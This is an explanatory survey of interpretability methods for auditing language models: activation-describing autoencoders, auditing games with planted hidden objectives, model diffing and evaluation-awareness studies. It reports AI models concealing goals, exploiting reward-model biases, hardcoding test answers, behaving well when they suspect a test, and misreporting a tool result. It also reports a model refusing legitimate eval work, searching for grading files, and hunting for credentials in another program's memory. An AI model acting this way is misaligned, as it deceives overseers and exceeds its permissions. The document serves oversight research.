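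The loss doesn't require a description to be readable or true. The reward depends only on the distance between two lists of numbers, so any text works if the reconstructor can decode it. The two models could develop a private code in which, for example, "blue seven" means a rabbit. In early experiments without the supervised start, some runs ended in garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

They could also settle on false sentences that carry useful information. If the verbaliser mentions a particular Korean king whenever a text concerns his dynasty, the reconstructor can learn that the king's name indicates the dynasty. This improves the reconstruction even if the text never mentions the king.

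Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by changing the wording of descriptions and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. If word order or unusual word choices carried the information, paraphrasing should destroy it. Shuffling the points in a description, paraphrasing it and translating it into French all caused only small drops in FVE, and the drops didn't grow during training. Shortening descriptions to two or three sentences, or rewriting them to remove contradictions, caused larger drops. These larger drops are weaker evidence of a code, because both changes also remove real content.

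These tests are good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. They can't rule out false claims that work as signals, because the king's name would remain after both paraphrasing and translation. To rule those out, the researchers had to compare the descriptions with the facts.

The researchers began with five tests where they knew what information an activation should contain. Scores rose during training for autoencoders built from three Claude models, so the descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved. Some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6 on one classification test. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they don't show that the autoencoders detect anything a reader would miss.

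The researchers also measured confabulation, meaning plausible but false claims in the descriptions. They ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract and check every claim the descriptions made about the text. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a description attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that doesn't contain it.

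The errors had some regularity:

- Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, the description got the subject right but named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention.
- Claims that recurred were more reliable. The researchers described the last ten tokens of each text separately, and found that a claim about the final token was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of earlier ones.
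- Deleting a true claim made the reconstruction worse, on average, than deleting a false one. The difference was too noisy to check individual claims.

A claim that recurs across descriptions is more credible because a random invention is unlikely to appear several times. But neighbouring activations contain much of the same information, so a systematic mistake could recur too. Repetition across adjacent tokens is therefore much weaker evidence than repetition across independent descriptions.

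The descriptions also agreed well with the features that sparse autoencoders found in the same activations. The descriptions are often more specific than the features, so this agreement mostly supports the descriptions' general themes rather than their specific details.

### Changing a rabbit to a mouse

As with a probe, a description could be accurate about information the model doesn't use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a couplet that other researchers used to study planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally follows with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line, the autoencoder's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

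The researchers edited the description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They gave both versions to the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

They then added this direction to the model's real activation at the line break, with α setting the strength:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

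For example, suppose activations have two dimensions, the first for rabbits and the second for mice. The reconstructor might turn the original description into (0.7, 0.2) and the edited one into (0.4, 0.6). Then Δ is (−0.3, 0.4), and dividing it by its length, 0.5, gives (−0.6, 0.8). If the real activation is (0.96, 0.28) and α is 0.5, the result is (0.66, 0.68), so the mouse component is now slightly larger than the rabbit component. Using the difference also cancels any error that the reconstructor makes on both descriptions.

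With enough steering, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The researchers say this worked roughly half the time. At steering strengths of 0.5 and above, no line ended in "rabbit". The most common endings were "mouse" and "house", but together they accounted for fewer than 80% of the lines, and some of the other lines were partly incoherent.

The researchers also tried a more direct edit, replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited description instead of adding the difference, but Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where they used an autoencoder trained on the layer that earlier work had linked to the plan. The Opus autoencoder may therefore have been trained on a layer where the plan has less influence.

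The rhyme experiment shows that editing the text can produce a direction that changes the model's behaviour as expected, but it is weaker evidence that the original description was right. The edited text contained the word "mouse" many times, so the direction might have made the model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had been planning to write "rabbit". The claim that the model was planning also relies on the earlier experiments with Haiku, which used a different method.

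Another experiment reduces this concern. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a system prompt suggesting that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, while the descriptions did mention it. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference at a single token of the prompt. The model gave odd numbers much more often than it had without steering, and more often than with a random steering direction. Neither "reward" nor "penalty" names a number, so the edit can't have worked just by promoting a word in the answer. However, the model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

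### Claims about thoughts that nobody can check

Auditors are most interested in descriptions of things that aren't in the transcript, such as a model's suspicion or intention. The measured error rates don't cover these claims, because the researchers could check only claims about the text. They apply the same rules of thumb to both kinds of claim, such as trusting repeated themes more than isolated details. This is reasonable, but nobody has shown that the rules work equally well for claims that go beyond the text.

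Suppose a description says that a model knows its answer is wrong and intends to hide this. The activation may contain both the knowledge and the intention, or only the knowledge, with the verbaliser adding the intention because it often accompanies such knowledge in stories. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser could in principle make inferences that go beyond the activation, but they suspect it is less able to do so than a model that can read the whole conversation, because the verbaliser sees only one activation at a time.

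The initial supervised training may also introduce error, because the verbaliser learned to imitate summaries that were Claude's guesses about what a language model would be thinking. The researchers accept that this introduces unknown biases, which they tried to limit by using mostly ordinary text instead of conversations with an assistant. When a description mentions thoughts and plans, some of that wording may still come from the summaries.

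The method has an advantage over asking the model about its intentions, because a deceptive model might lie, whereas training rewards the verbaliser for including whatever helps to rebuild the activation. But the verbaliser starts as a copy of the target, as did the oracles that missed their own fixations, so it could have similar blind spots. The method has still sometimes succeeded, as when autoencoders helped to uncover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model.

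The best way to support a claim about a model's thought is to test a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. From the claim about the rabbit, researchers could predict the end of the line before the model had written it. When descriptions suggested that an early version of Opus 4.6 was treating English-speaking users as Russian, researchers looked for a cause in the training data and found one. Similarly, if a description suggests that a model intends to hide an error, researchers should test whether it admits the error when circumstances change. If no such test is possible, the description remains a lead to investigate. Anthropic says it tries to corroborate findings with independent methods before fully trusting them.

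A description that mentions nothing suspicious is harder to interpret, because it contains no claim to test. For example, a model might be unable to put the trigger for a hidden behaviour into words, even though other methods can detect the trigger in its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are uncertain whether their autoencoders would detect such information.

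## Searching for failures nobody specified in advance

A probe detects only what its developers thought to label. Hollinsworth and colleagues built one to detect statements a model knows are false, so it would probably miss a model that subtly favours a particular country but says only what it believes. Training a probe for every failure on a long list would still leave out the ones nobody had thought of, and it would produce many false alarms. If a developer ran 500 probes and each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses, a harmless response would trigger five false alarms on average.

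An open-ended search begins with something unexplained, which may be odd behaviour in a transcript. If the behaviour looks normal, researchers can run the model on ordinary prompts and scan its activations for something that has no obvious reason to be there, such as a feature related to grading that is active while the model writes an omelette recipe.

The researchers then propose an explanation and test what it predicts. They can change the prompt to see which part triggers the behaviour, and use steering to check whether the model uses the representation they have found. They may also find the source of the behaviour in the training data, although outsiders can seldom search it. Lapuschkin and colleagues followed this pattern when they investigated the padding on aeroplane photographs.

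### English questions and Russian answers

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or Spanish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how Anthropic investigated this before releasing the model. Researchers could spot the problem without looking inside the model, but they couldn't tell its cause from the transcripts.

In one transcript, the model replied in Russian after the user mentioned vodka. The researchers ran a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in text, over the conversation. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka", which had seemed a likely trigger, appeared. The descriptions also suggested that the model had picked up slight, misleading cues and become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian.

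To test this, the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The model still replied in Russian, so the switch didn't depend on that word. This fits the descriptions but doesn't show that they were right about the user's supposed first language, because something else in the prompt could have triggered the switch.

The researchers next examined five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language (Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish), and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. The language that the model would switch to appeared persistently, well before the switch, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. The descriptions often contain false details, but if the languages had been random inventions, the wrong ones would have appeared too. However, the sample is small, and every transcript contained a switch. Similar transcripts in which the model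 kept to English would show whether the same representations occur without a switch.

The researchers then considered what training could produce this behaviour. Suppose someone collects conversations in several languages, translates the prompts into English and forgets to translate the answers. A model trained on this data sees some English questions with Russian answers and others with Korean or Arabic ones. It can predict an answer's language only by guessing the question's original language from small clues. The researchers suspected a mistake like this and later found training data that matched their description.

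This is the best evidence in the case because the hypothesis led to a specific prediction about data, and that prediction could easily have been wrong. Retraining the model without those pairs would test more directly whether they caused the behaviour.

A developer might have found the pairs without interpretability, by searching the data for English prompts with Russian answers. The descriptions made that search more likely by showing that the model treated the user as Russian from early in the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine what question they could have asked an activation oracle to get the same result.

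They also used descriptions to study a fault they call answer thrashing, in which Opus 4.6 calculated the right answer to a maths problem, such as 24, but kept writing a wrong one, such as 48. They already suspected that the model had memorised problems with incorrect answers, so they used the descriptions to investigate that hypothesis rather than to find a new one.

### A hidden objective planted on purpose

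A successful investigation shows that a method can work, but not how often it misses something. Researchers measure this with auditing games, in which auditors search a model organism for a planted flaw without knowing what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues held one in 2025 with four human teams.

The planted flaw concerned reward models. Developers often train a language model using a second model, the reward model, which scores the language model's answers by predicting how much people would like them. If the reward model has a bias, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, the language model can earn a high score by exploiting the bias instead of being useful.

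The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do this deliberately. They first trained it on text that included invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, like the preference for chocolate, while others were dangerous, like a bias against recommending a visit to the doctor. They then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The auditors had to find the objective behind the odd behaviours, so noticing individual ones, like the preference for chocolate, wasn't enough.

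*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in the game succeeded. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that success at this task in earlier work relied crucially on access to the training data, which contained the fictional study. The teams' success is therefore weaker evidence that reading activations works than it might seem.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to recreate the flawed model so that other researchers could study it. The recreated model also exploited some biases that it had read about but that the second stage of training had left out, so it seems to have learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

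The researchers then tried two text-only methods to uncover the biases the model was concealing. The first made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The second gave it the start of a third-person account of an assistant with strange habits and let it continue. In the original game, the first method revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. In the replication, neither worked after the researchers had trained the model to resist questioning.

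A sparse autoencoder was more promising. The researchers added up each feature's strength at the start of the model's replies and inspected the 20 strongest. One of these features was active during three behaviours that look unrelated: adding an unnecessary decimal place, recommending a film and encouraging the user to vote. It was also active on the documents about the fictional study.

An auditor might still have overlooked the feature, because in the original Llama model it responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text. A label based on ordinary data would therefore have been misleading. The researchers also knew what they were looking for and used prompts from the model's own training data. They are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know the answer.

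### Agents that repeat the game

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know what the flaw is. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, replaced human auditors with a language model agent that could question the flawed model, search its training data and inspect its features. Researchers can restart the agent as often as they like and give it different tools to see which ones help.

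The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It often stuck to an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Different runs can pursue different hypotheses. For example, five independent runs with a 13% chance each would include at least one success about half the time. But the process that combines the findings still has to identify the correct hypothesis.

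Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both key to winning. However, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents using the sparse autoencoder could succeed only when its training text included the documents about the fictional study. An autoencoder learns features for patterns that are common in its training text, and the biases of reward models almost never come up in ordinary text. The researchers worry that the successful autoencoder was just a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

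To remove this advantage, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a new sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder on general text without the fictional study. They gave these tools to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the original game. The agent had to find the root cause, meaning that the model knows its odd behaviours exploit the biases of reward models. The effect of each tool depended on how much of the training data the agent could search:

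| Training data the agent could search | Adding a natural language autoencoder | Adding a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Some agents found the root cause | No reliable gain |
| All of it | More successes | No reliable gain |
| Only the first stage, with the fictional study | No benefit | No reliable gain |

In a typical success without training data, the agent asked for a recipe, saw that it contained chocolate and read descriptions of the model's activations across the reply, some of which called the behaviour an example of known reward model biases. By contrast, the sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected this behaviour to the others.

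Agents that could search only the first-stage data did better than those that could search everything. They searched for phrases such as "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately. Agents that also had the later data seemed to assume that any misalignment came from it, so they mostly searched there. The autoencoder's descriptions were almost a distraction when a simple search was enough.

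The natural language autoencoder was trained on general text, but its two models began as copies of the flawed model and kept some of what it had learned about the study. When one of these copies linked chocolate to the biases of reward models, it may have drawn the link from its own weights instead of the activation. This hardly matters for the agent's task, which was to discover that the flawed model had learned about the study, because the copy could only have got that information from the flawed model. It would matter if an auditor wanted to find out what the flawed model was representing internally while it wrote the recipe.

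A greater difficulty is that the researchers knew which layer to read. They used one just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for the biases. When they trained natural language autoencoders on a layer two-thirds of the way through, the explanations often mentioned individual biases but never the general idea. An auditor who didn't know the answer might have chosen the later layer, which the same researchers used for their main evaluations. Reading several layers would reduce this risk but would require training an expensive autoencoder for each one.

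The descriptions mainly helped agents explain odd behaviours they had already seen, and didn't help them find significantly more. A single explanation covered dozens of behaviours in this game, but if a model had several unrelated flaws, a tool that explains what an auditor has noticed could leave most of them undiscovered.

### Internal tools on 56 models

Results from one flawed model may not apply to others, so Sheshadri and colleagues created 56 flawed models. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in some models with conversations that demonstrate it and in others with documents that describe it.

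They also trained every model not to confess, again in two ways. The weaker method trained the model to imitate evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary of the work, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this training and about 2% after the stronger method.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, submitting ten guesses each time. A run succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The researchers then gave it one additional tool at a time. Five of the tools read or changed activations: two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and an activation oracle.

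Hollinsworth and colleagues cite this study as a case where methods that use activations failed to help an auditing agent. The results are more mixed than that. On average, the five internal tools changed the success rate as follows:

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 |
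| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 either way |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 |

The internal tools therefore helped with the easiest models and made results slightly worse with the hardest. Results also differed greatly between tools. The activation oracle and one kind of steering each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours, while steering the model towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

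Text-based tools did much better. The best three raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They used a helper model to write many varied prompts, then had the flawed model continue raw text, write the user's next message or finish a reply someone else had started.

But much of that gain may come from how the researchers planted the flaws. Having the model continue raw text worked in more than 80% of runs on models trained with documents, presumably because those models had learned to write similar documents. On models trained with conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. The study is therefore good evidence that auditors should try inexpensive text-based tools first, but weaker evidence that those tools would expose a flaw that arose in some other way.

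### When an auditor has the clue and misses the flaw

Internal tools sometimes revealed relevant information that the agent failed to use. One planted behaviour was to pass impossible programming tests by writing the expected answers directly into the code. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

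When researchers steered a model towards honesty, it often generated false confessions of misalignment, which the agent wasted time investigating. A tool can therefore make an audit worse even if some of its clues are true, because the auditor has limited time and can't tell in advance which clues matter.

The sparse autoencoder helped in some cases. In one set of runs on a model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded once in 16 attempts with ordinary chat and eight times with the autoencoder. Features related to AI governance led the agent to ask about regulation, and the model's answers revealed the bias. The agent succeeded 14 times with the activation oracle and 15 times with each of two text-based tools.

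The differences between this study and the hidden-objective game make it hard to say which result is more typical. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test natural language autoencoders, and each of their internal tools read a fixed layer in every model. Their investigator was also a small model. They suggest that how researchers package a tool may matter less as agents become more capable. A better investigator might have recognised the programming clue, so the study doesn't show that the information was useless.

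### Comparing a model before and after training

A developer who saved a copy of a model before a stage of training can compare it with the later version to find what that stage changed. Researchers call this model diffing. It narrows the search considerably, because the developer can ignore anything the two versions share.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used a very simple version. They ran both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the new training. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the old model's activation from the new one's and averaged the result over all the samples:

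δ̄ⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ [h_new,j(xᵢ) − h_old,j(xᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is a text, j is the position of the token, N is the number of texts and h is the activation in the middle layer. Suppose activations have two dimensions, the second of which represents baking, and the new training was about cakes. Three texts might give:

| Ordinary text | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football report | (4, 0) | (4.1, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.9) |
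| Bread recipe | (1, 2) | (0.9, 3) | (−0.1, 1) |
| Court ruling | (−2, 1) | (−2, 2.1) | (0, 1.1) |

The average difference is (0, 1). The subjects of the texts have cancelled out, leaving the shift towards baking that the training added everywhere, even to a court ruling.

Minder and colleagues interpreted the real differences by turning them into lists of words, using the logit lens and a related method. They also used the differences to steer the new model while it answered unrelated requests. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks" and "investments", and when steered, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with investment tips.

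The researchers then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what the training had been for. It did more than twice as well at identifying the general objective as agents that could only chat with the two models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The second figure is presumably so high because the agents limited to chat rarely found the details. The researchers tested 33 flawed or altered models, built from seven original models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters.

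More elaborate comparisons use learned features. Researchers can adapt a sparse autoencoder from the old model to the new one and track which features change. They can also train a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns features for both models together, and look for features that only one model uses. Unlike an average difference, a list of changed features can separate several simultaneous changes, although each feature still needs a correct label.

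### Narrow training with broad effects

Comparisons of this kind are especially relevant to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misaligned in general. Six of the models that Minder and colleagues tested had become misaligned this way, after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take part in extreme sports. A developer who trained a model on financial advice would probably test its financial advice, but might never check whether its behaviour had changed elsewhere.

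In this case, the words found by the comparison showed the subject of the training but not the broader change. A list containing "stocks" and "investments" would look the same for a model trained on sensible financial advice. The agent used the comparison as a starting point, then discovered the recklessness from the steered answers and by asking its own questions. It reported that the financial model favoured extreme risks even outside finance.

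In 2025, OpenAI researchers connected emergent misalignment to features that represent kinds of character. Minder and colleagues cite this work as showing that these persona features can control whether the misalignment appears. They also cite work by Chen and colleagues on persona vectors, which are directions that represent character traits, and on using these vectors to control the traits during training.

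Persona vectors fall between a probe and an open-ended search. Researchers have to name a trait before they can find its direction, so the vectors can't reveal an unfamiliar trait. But researchers don't have to predict which training data will change the trait or in what situations the change will show. For example, a vector for recklessness could in principle flag a finance model as reckless before anyone thought to ask it about sports.

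### Flaws that may be too easy to find

The traces that Minder and colleagues found also raise doubts about the tests in this field, because most models with planted flaws come from narrow training, in which every example concerns the same subject. The model can lower its loss by shifting its activations towards that subject, whatever text it is processing. When the researchers removed the average difference from a model's activations, the model did worse on its new training data and better on unrelated text. They therefore suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting.

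An auditing tool could do well in a game by detecting this constant shift, without being able to detect a flaw that developed during broad training. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the shift, which suggests a way to build harder tests. In some cases, though, it also made the model learn the intended flaw less well. Other artefacts may also remain.

The malformed pairs behind the Russian replies were presumably a small part of a large and varied training set. If so, comparing average activations would probably have shown little, since this method works best when all the examples share a feature. Natural faults may often be like this, so success rates from games could overstate how many of them the same tools would find.

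AuditBench reduces this problem by planting each behaviour in several ways, and its results varied greatly between these methods. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which version best resembles future models, so they recommend testing tools on many kinds of model. All 56 models still come from narrow training. Llama also had quirks before the researchers altered it, so an agent that found a real problem other than the planted one would have been marked wrong.

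Auditors in most of these games also know that there is a flaw to find. In a real audit there may be none, and an auditor who always reports one would be of little use. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) therefore included models without a planted flaw. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. This is encouraging, but the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves, and two benign models are too few to estimate the rate of false alarms. A method that wrongly flagged a third of benign models would still clear both 44% of the time.

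Natural flaws whose causes developers have already found, such as the Russian replies, would make more realistic tests. A developer could keep the faulty version of the model and ask new auditors to explain it. But there are few such cases, and once a developer publishes the explanation, language models trained afterwards may have the answer in their training data.

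## What developers' audits of their own models have found

Developers also audit their new models before release and describe the results in system cards, the reports they publish with the models. Anthropic's cards contain detailed evidence on what internal methods add. Much of it concerns evaluation awareness, which can make behavioural tests misleading.

Outsiders can't repeat most of the experiments in the cards, because steering a model or reading its activations requires its parameters, which Anthropic doesn't release.

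### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 100 invented scenarios in which it could benefit by acting badly, for example by deleting evidence before a compliance scan. The model never misbehaved, but in more than 80% of its responses it remarked that the scenario looked like a test. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research, an outside tester, couldn't rule out that the model's low rate of deception was partly due to its awareness of being tested.

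Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to find out by steering. The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent the awareness. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between the model's activations on two prompts, for instance one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real scenario. They subtracted one direction at a time from the activations at every token and repeated the tests:

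| Test | Responses that mentioned a test, unsteered | Bad actions, unsteered | Bad actions, awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the self-interest test, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often, but suppressing only some of them led to bad actions. Subtracting ten random features of the same size led to no bad actions, so disturbing the model wasn't enough by itself to cause them. The highest rate of bad actions, 9%, probably overstates the usual effect, because it is the largest of 14 results and the researchers had tuned the steering strength to produce large effects without garbling the output. Even that rate was slightly lower than the roughly 11% for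 the model's predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, without steering.

Steering might also have weakened something other than awareness. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without its usual reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic accepts that this may reflect slightly degraded reasoning, and it can't rule out that some of the steering directions combine awareness with ethical behaviour.

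The researchers therefore also looked at ordinary variation in 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that didn't mention testing, four of the features predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance, so awareness, as these features measure it, explained little of the difference between aligned and misaligned responses.

Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. It adds that this needn't involve strategic deception, since recognising a test could remind the model of its principles. The behavioural result of 0 in 100 couldn't have revealed this dependence. But the 9% isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in use, because suppressing a representation differs from putting the model in a real situation.

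### Awareness that the model doesn't mention

Sonnet 4.5's suspicions were easy to count because it usually stated them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder to look for unstated suspicions in Claude Opus 4.6, whose Russian replies they had helped to explain.

The researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description of the activation at each one. A language model then judged whether each description referred to a test. The researchers counted a transcript as showing test awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97%.

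As a control, the researchers ran the method on 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff working with Claude Code, the company's coding tool. It flagged two of them (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations, and the researchers treated that rate as a rough level of background noise. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

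The 5% cut-off is uncertain because two in 50 is compatible with a true background rate as high as 14%. An evaluation with a reading of 6% or 7% might therefore not differ from ordinary use, though larger readings are more convincing.

Nobody can observe what the model actually believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the reading changed when the belief should have changed:

| Manipulation | Prediction | Result |
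|---|---|---|
| Compare evaluations with real use | Higher on evaluations | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, against 4% for coding transcripts |
| Steer towards or away from awareness | Rises or falls accordingly | As predicted on all six evaluations tested |
| Rewrite prompts to seem more realistic | Falls | Equal or lower on all 11 evaluations, though several differences were within noise |

In one rewrite, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it.

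The three manipulations have different weaknesses, so together their results are fairly good evidence that the reading tracks something about the model's awareness. Steering adds a direction for awareness to the same activations that the autoencoder then describes, so success partly shows that the autoencoder can describe what researchers added. The other two manipulations change the text, so the autoencoder might detect a benchmark's format in the activation and mention a test even if the model had not represented one. Some descriptions named the benchmark, as in "Consistent with swebench task format".

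The reading failed in one important case, a well-known Anthropic test in which the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Opus 4.6 sometimes said that this looked like a test, more often than the autoencoder detected awareness. But in one transcript where Opus 4.6 didn't say so, a description from the autoencoder read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

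The researchers think sampling was the main cause. If a response has 4,000 tokens and the model discusses its suspicion in 20 of them, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss that passage 78% of the time. But sampling can't be the whole explanation, because the descriptions didn't mention a test even at tokens right next to the model's own remark, so the autoencoder may have missed awareness elsewhere too.

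The sampling rule also explains why the reading isn't calibrated. Suppose that descriptions would refer to a test at 1% of the tokens in every transcript. The share of transcripts that count as aware then depends on how many tokens the researchers sample:

| Tokens sampled per transcript | Transcripts that count as aware |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 200 | 87% |

The model is the same in every row, so the readings are useful only for comparing evaluations or conditions that researchers measured in the same way. A reading of 39% doesn't mean the model is 39% sure it is in a test, or that it knows this in 39% of cases.

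Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and autoencoders for several open models, so anyone with enough compute can repeat the manipulations on those models. Only Anthropic can run them on Opus 4.6, so outsiders cannot test this result.

Any test that researchers publish may end up in a model's training data, which could let the model recognise it. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 includes a likely example. In December 2024, researchers published an experiment in which a fictional company called Jones Foods wanted a model to dismiss concerns about animal welfare. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a prompt in the same format, the model's reply didn't mention the experiment, but descriptions of its activations referred to Jones Foods and to December 2024.

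Anthropic also found that suppressing awareness in Opus 4.6 modestly increased certain kinds of misbehaviour, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

### A false report with an innocent cause

Internal methods can also suggest that behaviour is less sinister than it looks. During the same audit, researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately. Someone reading the transcript might conclude that it had decided to deceive the user about the tool.

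The autoencoder's descriptions suggested instead that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then used this stored answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, a diagram of how features combine to produce an answer. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem. When the model wrote its answer, it drew on both the stored result and the tool's, but more strongly on the stored one.

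The descriptions did refer to deception, but only once the model was giving the wrong report. The researchers take this to mean that the model noticed the discrepancy and hadn't planned it. Anthropic goes further in the system card, saying that the model afterwards interprets its behaviour as misleading and "even deceptive". To test this, the researchers had the model write the user's next message, and it produced questions such as "hmm, are you sure?"

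The graph is the best evidence here because it supports a specific explanation other than a plan to deceive. The lack of earlier references to deception is weaker evidence, since the descriptions could have missed them. Even if the discrepancy had an innocent cause, the model's report could still be dishonest, because the model could have told the user about the discrepancy if it recognised it while answering.

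In another case, Opus 4.6 refused to help make evaluation prompts harder to recognise, claiming that this would undermine safety testing. The request was meant to improve the tests, so Anthropic worried that the model was inventing an excuse. Features for harmful and deceptive requests were already active while the model processed the prompt, and no new features for concealment or false excuses became active when it gave its reason. This suggests the model had misjudged the request, although an autoencoder may lack a feature for this kind of excuse.

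### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview during training

Anthropic used these methods on a larger scale for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. The model's system card describes how researchers monitored transcripts from reinforcement learning. They chose features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress, then flagged transcripts where a feature reached the top 1% of its values in a comparison set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. The researchers then read the most worrying groups.

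For each feature, such a threshold by design flags about 1% of transcripts like those in the comparison set, even if nothing is wrong. Reviewers can therefore use the flags to choose which transcripts to read, but not to estimate how often the model misbehaves. In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the computer for the files that defined how it would be graded, and the model eventually found them.

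In another case, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. While it considered emptying them, a feature that researchers had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. This doesn't show that the model felt guilty. The workaround succeeded, but Anthropic was concerned that rewarding the model for something it represents as wrong could teach it to ignore other restrictions. The company sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring revealed, but never used the features' values directly as a training signal.

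### Awareness of breaking a rule

The researchers also studied coding sessions in which early versions of Mythos Preview acted too aggressively. In one session, a user asked the model to submit a signed code change, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. When it said so, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from another program's memory.

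Features for security risks and unsafe code were active during this search. According to Anthropic, the features and descriptions suggest that the model represented its actions as possibly unsafe, but they don't clearly show that it knew they were wrong.

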